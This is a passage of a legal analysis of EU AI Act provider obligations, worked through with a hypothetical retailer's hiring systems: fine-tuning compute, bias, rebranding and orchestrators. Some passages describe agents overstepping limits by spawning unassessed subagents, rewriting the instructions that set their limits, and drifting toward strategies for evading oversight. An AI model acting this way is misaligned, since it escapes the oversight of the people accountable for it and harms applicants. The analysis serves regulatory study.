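training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token when the model makes a prediction, and roughly four more when the software calculates how to correct the weights.

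Suppose the original developer trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The retailer fine-tunes all the weights in a single pass over its 25,000 applications, which total 50 million tokens at about 2,000 tokens each.

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold | one third of the original training | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
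| Fallback threshold, if the original figure is unknown | one third of 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| The retailer's fine-tuning | 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |

The retailer's run is 100,000 times below the threshold. It is also about 1,600 times below the fallback threshold for models without systemic risk, which applies here because the original training used less than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission allows a 30% error in such estimates, which is too small to change either result.

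When a company fine-tunes all the weights, the number of parameters cancels out, so the criterion compares only the numbers of tokens. The retailer would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, or 2.5 billion applications of this length. Repeated passes over the same data count, but the retailer would need 100,000 passes.

The European Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one example, it uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes the chip achieves half of that. At that rate, 16 chips would finish the retailer's run in about 45 minutes, but would need more than eight years to reach the threshold.

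The Commission does not count compute used only to evaluate a model, so the retailer can test its fine-tuned model for bias as thoroughly as it likes without moving closer to the threshold.

If the retailer crossed the threshold, its duties as a model provider would be limited to the modification. It would have to document what it had changed, and its copyright policy and public summary would cover only the data it had added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the modified model did too. The retailer would then have to notify the Commission and take on the additional duties for such models.

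It may also be unclear who has modified the model. Many developers offer fine-tuning through an API, where the customer uploads examples and the developer trains the model and keeps the new weights on its own servers. The European Commission would decide such cases individually and considers control over the weights potentially important, which suggests that the developer may be the one that modified the model. That does not necessarily mean the developer also modified the hiring system. The retailer chose the examples, ordered the training run and put the result to use, so it would be odd if it avoided Article 25 because the training ran on the developer's servers.

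### Models used only inside the company

Even above the threshold, the retailer might argue that it has not placed a model on the market, because it does not supply the model to anyone. Recital 97 gives this argument some support. Schnurr explains that the model rules do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes, those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights, and the model does not have systemic risk.

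Hiring does not meet the condition about people's rights, because ranking applicants can affect their rights to equal treatment and data protection. The European Commission lists internal use that affects the rights of people in the Union as an example of placing a model on the market. The retailer could more plausibly rely on the exemption if it fine-tuned a model to search its own building manuals.

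The conditions are vague for cases between these. Schnurr points out that a service to customers may come to depend on a back-office model that the company never supplies to anyone. For example, if the retailer used a model to plan warehouse shifts and later used those plans to set the delivery times on its website, the model might have become essential to a service. Schnurr worries that companies could accidentally take on a model provider's duties this way, although very few currently fine-tune on a scale where it would matter.

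The exemption also covers only models, so the retailer cannot use it to avoid the rules for high-risk systems.

### How a small run can change the hiring system

Fine-tuning can make the company a provider of the hiring system even if the run is 100,000 times below the threshold in the guidelines on models, as in the calculation above, because the definition of substantial modification contains no compute threshold. The company's status depends instead on whether the run affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which it was assessed. Schnurr gives retraining that alters accuracy across subgroups as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

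Suppose the vendor's tests showed that the system wrongly excludes 10% of suitable applicants from the shortlist, whether or not they have had a career break. After fine-tuning, it excludes 6% of those without a break and 18% of those with one. If one suitable applicant in five has had a break, the overall error rate falls from 10% to 8.4%. The retailer could truthfully report that the system has become more accurate, although it now wrongly excludes nearly twice as many of the applicants who took a break, many of them to look after children.

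Past hiring decisions can easily have this effect. They record what recruiters did, which may differ from what they should have done. If recruiters marked down applicants for career breaks, the model learns to do the same. The files also don't show how rejected applicants would have performed in the job, so neither the model nor the retailer can learn from the data that a rejection was a mistake.

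Testing the fine-tuned system against old hiring decisions would not reveal the problem. If the retailer kept back 2,000 old applications and checked how often the system agreed with the recruiters, agreement would probably rise, because the retailer trained the model to match their decisions, including the prejudiced ones. A better test would have experienced recruiters rate a sample of CVs afresh, without names or dates, and would compare the system's mistakes with theirs for each group.

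To compare groups, the retailer may need to know applicants' ethnic origin or disabilities, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. According to Mondaq, the Digital Omnibus allows both providers and deployers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with appropriate safeguards. The retailer therefore does not have to become a provider to check whether its fine-tuning has made the system less fair.

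If the test shows a shift like the one above, the retailer has very probably made a substantial modification, unless the vendor planned for it. Even a good result may not rule this out, because Article 10 sets quality requirements for the training data, including an examination for possible bias, and the vendor has never seen the retailer's files. Arguably, any new training set affects compliance until someone has examined it. This seems too strict for a few hundred harmless examples that teach the system department names, but it is reasonable for 25,000 decisions about people.

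The purpose may also have changed. The fine-tuned system ranks applicants partly by how closely they resemble the retailer's past hires, and that resemblance may have little relation to the competency profile in the vendor's assessment.

Fine-tuning can also make a retailer a provider when the retailer starts from the general-purpose assistant instead of the vendor's system. Point (c) then applies, and the fine-tuning run is strong evidence of a new purpose because training a model on 25,000 hiring decisions is deliberate, whereas a manager might paste a CV into an assistant without much thought.

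### Routine retraining

Schnurr contrasts adding new kinds of company data with a more ordinary practice, in which the personnel department periodically retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications. The data is the same kind as before, but the system's performance may shift slightly across demographic groups. Schnurr treats this as one of the ambiguous cases.

There are good reasons to treat annual retraining more leniently than the first run on the retailer's own decisions. The vendor can plan for retraining when it knows what the data will look like. It could specify the format, the procedure and a test that each new version must pass, such as that no group's error rate may rise by more than two percentage points. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and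 documented them. Annual retraining is not quite continuous learning, but the definition of substantial modification exempts foreseen changes in any case.

If the retailer has already become the provider through its first fine-tuning run, it could plan for annual retraining in its own conformity assessment. It could then update the system each year without repeating the assessment, provided that each version stays within the planned limits.

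Retraining adds the risk of a feedback loop. Recruiters mostly interviewed the people the system ranked highly, so last year's hiring decisions partly reflect its rankings. If the system marks down candidates with career breaks, fewer of them get jobs, and the next training set seems to confirm that they are poor candidates. When a system continues to learn, Article 15 requires its provider to reduce such feedback loops as far as possible.

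These effects may be too small to notice in any one year. If the gap between two groups widens by one percentage point each year, every update stays within a two-point limit when the retailer compares it with the previous version, but after six years the gap has grown by six points. The retailer should therefore compare each version with the one that went through the conformity assessment. Schnurr suggests a similar safeguard, a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but notes that it would add to companies' compliance work.

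Under the rules for models, the European Commission counts all versions that a developer derives from the same large initial training run as one model, even if the developer sells them under new names. An improved version from the underlying model's developer may therefore still be the same model in law, while a hiring system that switches to it may need a new conformity assessment.

### Choosing prompts to avoid provider status

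If fine-tuning may make the retailer a provider, the retailer has a reason to seek the same result another way. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) suggests that deployers might use prompts instead of fine-tuning so that they can argue that they have not substantially modified the system, even when the effect is the same. The paper calls such behaviour "avoision", which means keeping to the letter of the law while defeating its aim and saving money. It cites estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some AI systems and models into compliance. Its argument is a prediction, and it acknowledges that there was little documented evidence of companies avoiding the Act in this way.

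The retailer could easily paste 40 past decisions into the ranking system's instructions and tell the system to judge new applicants the same way. The vendor's weights would stay the same, but the system might still start marking down applicants for career breaks.

Yew and colleagues describe fine-tuning too narrowly, as training the last layer of a neural network. The retailer's run adjusts the weights in every layer. Another common method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones at many points in the network. They use "prompt-tuning" to mean writing text prompts, but the term also has a more technical meaning, in which software learns a string of numbers to put before the input. A company could easily avoid a rule that relied on their definitions by choosing a training method the definitions did not cover.

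Article 3(23) avoids this weakness because it covers any change to an AI system, whatever the technique. If 40 examples in a prompt raise the error rate for people with career breaks from 10% to 18%, they affect the system's accuracy as much as a training run with the same result. The retailer's argument that it "only" changed a prompt is therefore weak on the Act's wording.

Even under an effects-based test, the quality requirements for training data in Article 10 cover the 25,000 decisions in the fine-tuning run but probably not the 40 in the prompt, although someone may have picked those 40 less carefully. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and examples in a prompt do not fit any parameters.

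Effects are also harder to prove than techniques. A training run leaves a data set, a computing bill and a new weights file, all of which an authority can ask to see. An earlier version of a prompt may leave no trace once someone edits it. An effect is found only if someone measures it, and a retailer that wants to remain a deployer has little reason to do so.

Schnurr suggests adding quantitative thresholds to the general criteria where feasible, provided they do not favour one technology over another. Thresholds would make it harder to argue about what "affected" means, but the retailer could still choose the groups and the measure of error that made its system look best. Yew and colleagues describe a similar problem, "fairwashing", and cite research showing that a company can search systematically for a fairness metric that justifies an unfair decision. They propose that the EU consider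 requiring independent third-party risk assessments. A cheaper step would be for the vendor to fix the test in advance and require its customers to run it after every change to the weights or the prompt.

A company may prefer prompts to fine-tuning because they are easier for people to oversee, not because it wants to avoid the law. A recruiter can read 40 examples in a prompt, notice that they all favour unbroken careers, and delete them, but nobody can read 70 billion weights in this way. If the two methods work equally well, a retailer might reasonably choose the prompt for that reason alone, though it would still need to measure how the prompt affects each group of applicants.

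## Presenting a vendor's subagent under the company's own name

The retailer could also change only the branding of the vendor's CV-ranking system. On the vendor's settings page, an employee enters "Hiring assistant" as the product name and uploads the retailer's logo. Recruiters now use the "Hiring assistant", and the careers page tells applicants that it will read their CVs. Neither the tool nor the page shows the vendor's name. The retailer has probably become the system's provider under Article 25(1)(a), even though the system ranks applicants as it did before.

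Point (a) applies when a company puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, even if it makes no technical change. Unlike point (b), it makes no exception for changes the vendor planned, so the retailer can become a provider by filling in a branding field the vendor built for that purpose. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Thinking of affixing your logo to an AI system* (2026), the company whose brand appears takes on full responsibility even if the original provider did the rebranding work. The firm also suggests giving the vendor a limited licence to use the company's trademark in the user interface. This is sensible, but the licence would also be good evidence that the trademark is on the system.

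The rule makes sense as a way of finding the responsible company. Article 16 requires a provider to show its name and contact address on the system, or on the packaging or documents if that is impossible. If another company's name takes its place, a person with a complaint will go to that company. The rule is harder to justify by what the retailer knows or controls, because uploading a logo gives it no influence over the system's nature or performance. Härting's *Provider or operator*, a law firm's guide, explains that providers bear most of the duties because they have the most influence over both.

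The retailer can rename the interview scheduler without triggering point (a), because the scheduler is not high-risk. Härting reports that lawyers still disagree about whether branding alone can make a company the provider of a system that is not high-risk. The question matters mainly for the transparency rules, which require providers to mark AI-generated content.

Renaming an older system may have no effect either, because the high-risk rules would apply to such a system only if its design changed significantly, and adding a logo is unlikely to count. If the vendor first sold its system in 2026, the retailer could perhaps rename it in 2028 without taking on a provider's duties.

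### Own-brand products in EU product law

Point (a) resembles a long-standing rule for physical goods. When a supermarket sells a kettle under its own brand, EU product law generally treats the supermarket as the manufacturer, even if another company designed and built the kettle. The EU's 2008 model provisions for product laws apply this rule to any importer or distributor that places a product on the market under its own name or trademark.

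In the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, Article 25(3) sets a similar rule for high-risk AI systems that are safety components of certain products, such as machines. If the component goes on the market with the machine under the machine manufacturer's name, that manufacturer is also the provider of the AI system.

In 2022, the Court of Justice interpreted a related rule on liability for defective products in a case about a coffee machine that had caused a fire. Saeco, a Philips subsidiary, had made the machine, which carried both companies' trademarks. The Court held that Philips counted as a producer because it had put its name on the machine or allowed someone else to do so, and that the claimant did not have to show that Philips had presented itself as the maker in any other way. The AI Act is a different law, but the case suggests that a company cannot easily avoid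 point (a) by leaving the vendor's name next to its own.

Point (a) is broader in one respect than the rule for own-brand goods, which applies to companies that supply a product to others. A retailer that paints its logo on a forklift it bought for its own warehouse does not become the forklift's manufacturer. Point (a) doesn't mention supply, and it expressly includes deployers, who by definition use a system. Whether the retailer becomes the provider of a subagent that carries its name therefore depends on where the name appears and who sees it.

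### From an internal label to a product for sale

The least visible name is a label in the orchestrator's configuration. The retailer's engineers might register the vendor's system as "hiring_assistant" so that the orchestrator can send CVs to it, while recruiters still see the vendor's product name. This is very unlikely to make the retailer a provider, because the label describes a function rather than naming the retailer, and it is part of the retailer's software rather than the vendor's product.

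According to commentary cited in DFN's *Infobrief Recht 1 / 2026*, a legal newsletter from Germany's research network, whether software carries a company's name depends on the circumstances, such as the design of the user interface. A name in the instructions for use may sometimes be enough. A configuration file is neither a user interface nor instructions for use. Every company that connects a subagent has to name it, so if names in configuration files counted, almost anyone who ran an orchestrator with a high-risk subagent could become a provider.

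A persona that only staff see is much harder to classify. Point (a) does not require anyone outside the company to see the name, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the definition of an AI system does not distinguish between internal and external systems.

Two guides for businesses also accept that a name shown only to staff can count, although they apply the general definition of provider. In *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a company is a provider if it builds an internal tool on an open model and offers it to its team under the company's name. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #22* describes an employer that sets up a general-purpose system to answer questions about internal policies. The employer could be a provider if it puts this "AI Assistant" into service under its own name, but would probably remain a deployer if it did not rebrand it. Both companies have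 built or configured something, whereas the retailer has only changed a name, but for a high-risk system the name is enough under point (a).

The main argument against counting a name that only staff see is that it misleads nobody. The vendor's name is still in the contract and the instructions for use, and an authority can quickly find out who made the system by asking the retailer. Much business software also lets customers put their logo on the login page, and if that were enough to make them providers, many employers would become providers without intending to.

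Härting's rule of thumb is that the more a company presents a system as a standalone product, the more likely the company is to be the provider. The retailer's logo in the corner of a page that still carries the vendor's product name only shows whose account it is. If the retailer's name and logo have replaced the vendor's, recruiters see the system as the retailer's product, and point (a) probably applies. The words "Hiring assistant" alone are a borderline case, because a generic description is not obviously anyone's name or trademark. The retailer can avoid the question by keeping the vendor's product name and adding no brand of its own.

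Freshfields notes that a deployer must inform people if a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them. A notice on the careers page such as "we use an AI system to rank applications" cannot trigger point (a), because otherwise deployers would become providers by obeying the Act. But if the page brands the system as a "Hiring Assistant", with the retailer's name, logo and a cartoon face, it presents the system to applicants as the retailer's own product, and point (a) very probably applies. Applicants never operate the system and would blame the employer whatever it was called, but the provision does not depend on whether the name has misled anyone.

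Resale is the clearest case. Mishcon de Reya gives the example of a financial firm that buys a credit-scoring system, puts its own logo on it and offers it to other businesses. If the retailer sells the "Hiring Assistant" to other employers, it is the provider and its customers are deployers. It would only be a distributor if it passed the system on under the vendor's name.

A retailer may supply the "Hiring Assistant" to other employers without noticing. Many shops belong to franchisees, which are separate companies that hire their own staff. If the retailer gives them access to the system as part of the franchise, it is supplying it to other employers, even if it charges nothing extra.

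### What a contract can change

Point (a) applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated". Points (b) and (c) have no such clause, and neither does the rule for product manufacturers in Article 25(3). *Recital 84*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, repeats the clause in almost the same words, and the European Commission repeats it in a footnote to its draft classification guidelines. Neither the recital nor the footnote explains it.

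One possible reading is that a contract can prevent the change of role, so the retailer could use its own name and remain a deployer if the vendor agrees to keep the provider's duties. The best argument for this reading is that the clause on contractual arrangements would otherwise be unnecessary. Companies can already agree on who does the work without special permission in the Act. For example, a retailer that becomes a provider under point (b) can pay the vendor to write its technical documentation.

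EU law on medical devices shows that such a rule is workable. Under Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation, a company that sells a device under its own name normally takes on the manufacturer's duties. An importer or distributor does not take on these duties if it has an agreement with the manufacturer under which the label identifies the manufacturer as such and the manufacturer remains responsible for meeting the requirements.

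On the other reading, the contract only divides the work and the cost between the two companies. DFN takes this view, as does Mishcon de Reya, which warns that a deployer remains liable under the Act even if it tries to reallocate the duties by contract. The Act's wording supports this reading better, because the clause refers to obligations rather than to the role of provider. Under Article 25(2), the original provider loses its role whenever one of the three triggers occurs, with no exception for contracts. If a contract could also free the retailer from its duties towards the authorities, the system might have no responsible provider. The medical device rule avoids this problem because the manufacturer's name stays on the label, whereas a private agreement between the retailer and its vendor gives applicants and authorities no such information.

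The second reading is therefore safer to plan for, although the first is plausible and the Commission could still adopt it in its guidelines on Article 25. The retailer's contract can require the vendor to carry out the tests, maintain the documentation and compensate the retailer for losses. But the contract does not bind a market surveillance authority, which can still hold the retailer to a provider's duties. If the vendor has failed to do the work, the retailer's remedy is a claim against the vendor.

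Härting argues that who becomes the provider depends on what companies do, including whose name the system bears, but that a contract can still affect the outcome by shaping what they do. For example, the vendor could require customers to keep its product name on every screen and forbid them to add their own. A retailer that complied would not trigger point (a), so it would not need to rely on the disputed clause.

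### Vendors that never use their own name

Some vendors make white-label products, which are left unbranded so that customers can add their own names. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) describes many websites and apps that run other organisations' models under their own trademark without disclosing whose they are. It classifies the organisations behind these sites and apps as both providers and deployers under the transparency rules.

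The original maker's position is less certain. A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI* asks whether a company that makes a white-label high-risk system is a provider, since the definition requires a provider to market the system under its own name. This doubt does not apply to the vendor in the retailer's example, which has already assessed and sold its system under its own name. The vendor would stop being the provider of the system the retailer has renamed but would remain the provider for its other customers.

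If the vendor has never used its own name, the retailer may have a more serious problem. The vendor could argue that it never had a duty to carry out a conformity assessment, so the retailer might have none to rely on. It could also argue that it has no duty to cooperate under Article 25(2), because that duty falls on the *provider* that first put the system on the market. The retailer could answer that a vendor whose name appears in the contract and the manual has supplied the system under its own name, even if that name never appears on screen. The retailer would do better to ask for the conformity assessment before it buys.

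Branding can also shift responsibility to a company with few assets. In a conference presentation, Hüger and Radtke (2025) describe how a business might avoid provider status by putting the name of a limited-liability subsidiary on a system. The provider's duties would pass to the subsidiary because the new provider displaces the old one. The subsidiary might satisfy the wording of point (a) but be unable to pay a large fine or repair the system. An authority would presumably look closely at a subsidiary that only lent its name.

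### One branded answer from several vendors

An orchestrator can also hide the vendors without visibly renaming any of their systems. Suppose it sends each application to three high-risk products from different vendors: the CV-ranking system, a language test and a tool that marks work samples. It combines the results into a single message that recommends an interview and gives an overall score of 84. The message has the heading "Hiring Assistant" and the retailer's logo, and the recruiter never sees the vendors' own screens.

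Taken literally, point (a) may not apply to any of the three vendors' products, because the retailer's name is on the combined answer and not on the products themselves. But the commentary that DFN cites looks to the user interface for software, and the only name a recruiter sees there is the retailer's. On that reading, point (a) might apply three times. The retailer would then become the provider of three systems it cannot inspect, and the vendors would no longer be the providers of the systems the retailer uses. It seems more sensible to treat the retailer as putting a newly assembled system into service under its own name, which leaves each vendor responsible for its own product.

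This only works if the retailer has assembled something new. If the orchestrator takes the vendor's ranking and only adds a friendly sentence, the retailer has renamed the ranking system. The same is probably true if the ranking makes up 95% of the overall score and the other two products almost never change the result. Otherwise, a company could avoid point (a) by adding a second source that has little or no effect on the result.

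The draft guidelines do not settle the matter. The Commission treats combined configurations as a single system for high-risk classification, but Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) finds it unclear whether this approach applies in other contexts, or where a single system begins and ends. Schnurr also finds it unclear how to divide responsibility between the providers of the components and the company that orchestrates them. Suppose the language test turned out to mark down people with a stammer. Its vendor would still have a provider's duty to correct it if the retailer had assembled a new system, but not if point (a) had made the retailer the test's provider in the vendor's place.

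The retailer could show each vendor's name beside its part of the score. Recruiters would then know which product to question when a result looked wrong, and it would be harder to argue that the retailer had presented the three products as its own. The retailer would probably still be the provider of the combined system, because the overall score and recommendation would carry the retailer's name.

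## An orchestrator that rewrites its subagents without a human decision

Suppose a retailer licenses an orchestrator from a software company, which sells it as a general-purpose system and has not classified it as high-risk. A shop manager tells the orchestrator to "fill the vacancies" and goes home. The orchestrator creates a subagent called "candidate screener", writes its instructions, gives it access to the CV database and has it rank 340 people, instead of sending the applications to the vendor's CV-ranking system. Nobody at the retailer chose to create the subagent, and perhaps nobody there knows it exists.

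If an employee had written the same instructions for regular use, the retailer would very probably have become a provider under Article 25(1)(c). Here the orchestrator wrote them, and software cannot be a provider. Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* quotes the Act's definition, which covers only "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". The parties listed in Article 25 are also people or organisations. Applying the article therefore requires deciding whose act the orchestrator's change was.

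Schnurr describes a similar case, in which the provider of a general-purpose system adds tool use, planning and reasoning, and a company connects the system to its information systems. The system then begins to contribute to high-risk purposes, although nobody deployed it for them. Schnurr considers point (c) "not well-suited" to such cases because the purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour and not from a deliberate choice to deploy it that way. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes the broader criticism that the Act tacitly assumes that AI systems have clear boundaries when companies deploy them, that their risks stay fairly stable, and that the humans involved have clearly separate roles.

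Schnurr leaves open whether responsibility should fall on the agent's provider or on the company in whose environment the agent acts. It is also possible that nobody becomes a new provider.

### The retailer as the party that uses the orchestrator

The retailer uses the orchestrator under its own authority, gave it the goal and connected the CV database. Osmond and Jego argue that an agent's prompt and tools set the limits of its purpose, which supports treating the result as the retailer's act. They were responding to the UK's data protection authority, which had worried that an agent's purposes might be too broad. They argue that if an agent reaches personal data it does not need, someone failed to restrict its access. On this view, the orchestrator could rank applicants only because people gave it a broad goal and the CVs.

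Data protection authorities reason similarly. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish authority published guidance on agents in February 2026, taking the view that an agent's autonomy does not displace legal responsibility. Processing by the agent remains attributable to the organisation that deploys it and determines the purposes and essential means of that processing. The Dutch authority warned in the same month that organisations remain fully accountable for the agents they deploy.

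This shows that the retailer is responsible for what the orchestrator does with applicants' data. But the retailer would have responsibilities as a mere deployer too, and point (c) requires it to have modified the system's intended purpose. Osmond and Jego's view that the original developer cannot foresee the intermediate steps an agent will take also makes it harder to argue that the retailer modified that purpose, since a shop manager is unlikely to foresee steps that the developer can't.

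A rule in the Digital Omnibus suggests that the retailer did not become a provider. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to a recital, the ban applies to deployers only if they use a system for that purpose, not if it generates such material by accident. By analogy, the retailer would become a provider only if it had aimed to have applicants ranked. The analogy is loose, since the ban defines a prohibited act while Article 25 determines who counts as a provider, but both depend on what a deployer uses a system for.

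Much therefore depends on the manager's instruction. "Fill the vacancies" is already a hiring goal, and the ordinary way to meet it is to choose among the applicants. A retailer that gives this instruction with 340 CVs cannot plausibly call a ranking of the applicants unexpected. The case would be different if the manager had asked the orchestrator to "reduce overtime costs" and it had ranked existing staff by reliability to decide who should lose shifts. That is probably also a high-risk use, but the orchestrator would have supplied most of the purpose.

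Even in the overtime case, the retailer's position changes once someone with responsibility learns of the subagent and keeps using it. The instructions are then the retailer's own practice, and it should not matter that software wrote them. A retailer might try to avoid this by never checking what the orchestrator creates, so an authority would probably also ask what the retailer ought to have known.

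The retailer might also be a provider under Article 3(3), as a body that *has* an AI system developed. The definition does not require the developer to be human. But having something developed normally means ordering it, and the manager asked for new staff, not a ranking tool.

### The software company that built the orchestrator

The software company designed the function that creates subagents and presumably advertised it. If the company marketed the orchestrator for any business task without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the orchestrator was already high-risk under paragraph 12 of the draft classification guidelines. The European Commission also makes the provider responsible for assessing whether its system is intended for a high-risk use. On this reading, Article 25 does not apply. The software company was the provider of a high-risk system from the start and failed to carry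 out the conformity assessment, and the retailer is the system's deployer.

The recital on intimate images is stricter with providers than with deployers, which supports this answer. The ban covers systems intended to generate such material, and also systems without reasonable safeguards for which it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Reproducibility would be a useful test for orchestrators. The software company could give its orchestrator the instruction "fill the vacancies" 100 times, with invented CVs. If the orchestrator created a ranking subagent in 70 runs, the company could not call the retailer's case an accident. As a safeguard, the company could also have required approval before the orchestrator gave any subagent access to CVs.

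Gardhouse and colleagues give another reason. They note that software providers in the United States have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users, which can undermine risk management when the users have little practical control. The retailer can restrict what the orchestrator can access, but it cannot redesign how the orchestrator decides that a new subagent is needed.

However, the software company does not know what its customers connect to its system. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that some risks arise only once a model is part of an agent with particular tools and surroundings. Schnurr points out that a provider with many customers may be unable to monitor everything they do with its system.

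This answer also depends on the company's sales material and terms. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a provider's stated purpose is decisive or whether authorities may look at how customers use an agent. They welcome the draft guidelines for clarifying this. If the software company has clearly and consistently excluded hiring, the orchestrator does not become high-risk under paragraph 12, however often it creates ranking subagents.

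### No new provider

One could also argue that the orchestrator's intended purpose has not changed, because the Act ties that purpose to the provider's documents and nobody has rewritten them. On this view, the orchestrator has merely acted outside its purpose, as a malfunctioning machine does. Fairness supports this reading, because a provider must complete the conformity assessment before putting a system into service, and the retailer could not have assessed a subagent it did not know about. It would also be odd to say that anyone had given a system a new purpose if the candidate screener ran for twenty minutes before the software deleted it.

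The problem with this answer is that an unassessed system has ranked 340 people and nobody had a duty to assess it. The answer also rewards companies for knowing less about their subagents. A retailer that requires a recruiter to approve every new subagent probably becomes a provider, because the approval is a human decision, while a retailer that lets the orchestrator run unsupervised would remain a deployer.

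Yet the Spanish authority wants approval in such cases. According to Nannini and colleagues, it has adopted a "rule of 2", under which an agent should not do all three of the following without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action that affects individuals. The candidate screener would do all three if it also sent the invitations. CVs are untrusted input because anyone can submit one and put anything in it.

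The third answer is probably right for an unexpected use that the retailer stops as soon as it finds out. It is much less convincing for "fill the vacancies", where the retailer supplied both the hiring goal and the CVs. In that case, the retailer is the better candidate for provider under point (c), unless the software company's own marketing had already made the orchestrator high-risk. Schnurr has asked the AI Office for guidance on how point (c) applies to such agents. Until the Office responds, a company that gives an orchestrator broad hiring goals should expect to be held responsible for how the orchestrator pursues them.

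### Changes that a provider determines in advance

An orchestrator can also alter a system that is already high-risk. Suppose the vendor of the CV-ranking system lets customers add instructions, tools and helper subagents, and the retailer lets the orchestrator revise these every week to fill vacancies faster. The retailer may become a provider under Article 25(1)(b) if the revisions amount to a substantial modification. The changes are easier to attribute to the retailer here, because someone there decided to let the orchestrator make them.

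The exemption in Article 43(4) for systems that continue to learn might cover these revisions, and annual retraining too, if the vendor determined and documented them at the initial assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the wording from before the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's *Recital 128* says the provider must also have assessed the changes, and it describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

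An orchestrator that rewrites an instruction after poor results arguably does this, even though no model's weights change. But the recital refers to *how* a system carries out its functions. A new subagent that checks applicants' social media adds a function, so it does not fit the description well. The recital also gives a change of software architecture as an example of what may affect compliance, and growing from one agent to six arguably changes a system's architecture.

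Whether rewriting counts as learning may not matter much, since the general definition of substantial modification exempts foreseen changes anyway. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar result without relying on Article 43(4). In their view, an agent has not been substantially modified when it selects tools from a documented catalogue, adapts to examples within a session or looks up documents, as long as the provider foresaw, tested and documented this behaviour and assessed its risks. Under either argument, the vendor has to define in advance what the orchestrator may change.

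Tools are the easiest to define because the vendor can list them, but Nannini and colleagues point out that *k* tools used over *n* steps allow up to *kⁿ* different sequences. With six tools and five steps there are 7,776, which a vendor could perhaps test automatically. With 20 tools and eight steps there are 25.6 billion, which is too many to test, so the vendor would have to define a permitted class of tools instead, such as tools that only read data. If the orchestrator can find and connect new tools by itself, the vendor's list can also become incomplete. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the conformity assessment then describes a catalogue that may already be out of date.

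Instructions are harder, because the possible texts are unlimited. The vendor could supply a template in which the orchestrator fills in only the job title, the location and qualifications from an approved competency profile. The vendor could also require every new version to pass a fixed test before use, as with annual retraining. The test alone might not be enough, since Article 43(4) refers to changes to the system *and* its performance, and a test defines only acceptable performance. Using both the template and the test comes much closer to what the article requires.

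The vendor could specify a few permitted types of subagent, such as one that translates CVs and one that checks them for missing pages, and set maximum permissions for each. A clause allowing "any subagent needed to complete the task" would be no better than one allowing any tool. The surrounding software should also reject anything outside the permitted range, because an orchestrator that can rewrite instructions might rewrite the one that sets its limits.

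None of this allows the orchestrator to change the system's purpose. Recital 128 treats a system whose intended purpose has changed as a new AI system, and its exception for learning covers only changes to the algorithm and its performance. If the orchestrator starts using the CV-ranking system to choose staff for redundancy, a template for hiring instructions will not cover that use. Article 43(4) does not help in the case of the candidate screener either, because the changes must have been determined at the initial conformity assessment, and the provider of the general-purpose orchestrator never carried one out.

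### Behavioural drift

A system may also change without a human or software rewriting its instructions. Nannini and colleagues call this emergent behavioural drift. An agent may find new ways to use its tools, combine them in undocumented ways, develop strategies for evading oversight, or build up a memory across sessions that gradually alters what it does. For example, the CV-ranking system might store a note each time a recruiter rejects one of its suggestions. After a thousand notes, it may rank people quite differently, although its model, instructions and tools are the same.

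They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market. They start from the definition of substantial modification, which requires comparing the current system with the one the provider assessed. But an agent built on a language model can give different results for the same input even when it hasn't changed, so a provider that sees different results has to find out whether they are ordinary variation or a real shift.

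Suppose 41% of applicants with a career break reach the shortlist one week and 37% the next. If there are 200 such applicants each week, a difference of this size could easily be chance. The vendor could find out whether the system changed by restoring the first week's version, including its memory and tools, and running both versions many times on the same CVs. If it kept no copy of the earlier state, it cannot distinguish drift from random variation, and nobody can measure whether a substantial modification has occurred.

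Nannini and colleagues infer from this that a provider does not meet several of the Act's rules if it cannot detect when its system leaves the assessed range. Such a provider cannot show that the system is still accurate and robust (Article 15), that humans can oversee it effectively (Article 14), or that its logs make its operation traceable (Article 12). It also fails its duty to monitor the system after sale (Article 72).

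The reasoning is persuasive, but the word "currently" needs qualifying. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, when the high-risk rules were still due to apply that August. For hiring, the rules now apply from December 2027, so the conclusion describes what a vendor will have to show then. The conclusion is also limited to untraceable drift. A vendor that can restore and compare earlier versions can at least check whether its system has changed too much, though it may find that it has. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that measured three kinds of drift in groups of agents, which suggests that tracing drift is possible in principle. Rath also found that performance does not decline at a steady rate, so a few early measurements may give false reassurance.

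Drift fits poorly with the Blue Guide's test for software, which relies on a distinct event, such as an update, after which someone makes the changed product available. When an agent drifts, the same installation may behave differently without any update or new supply. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

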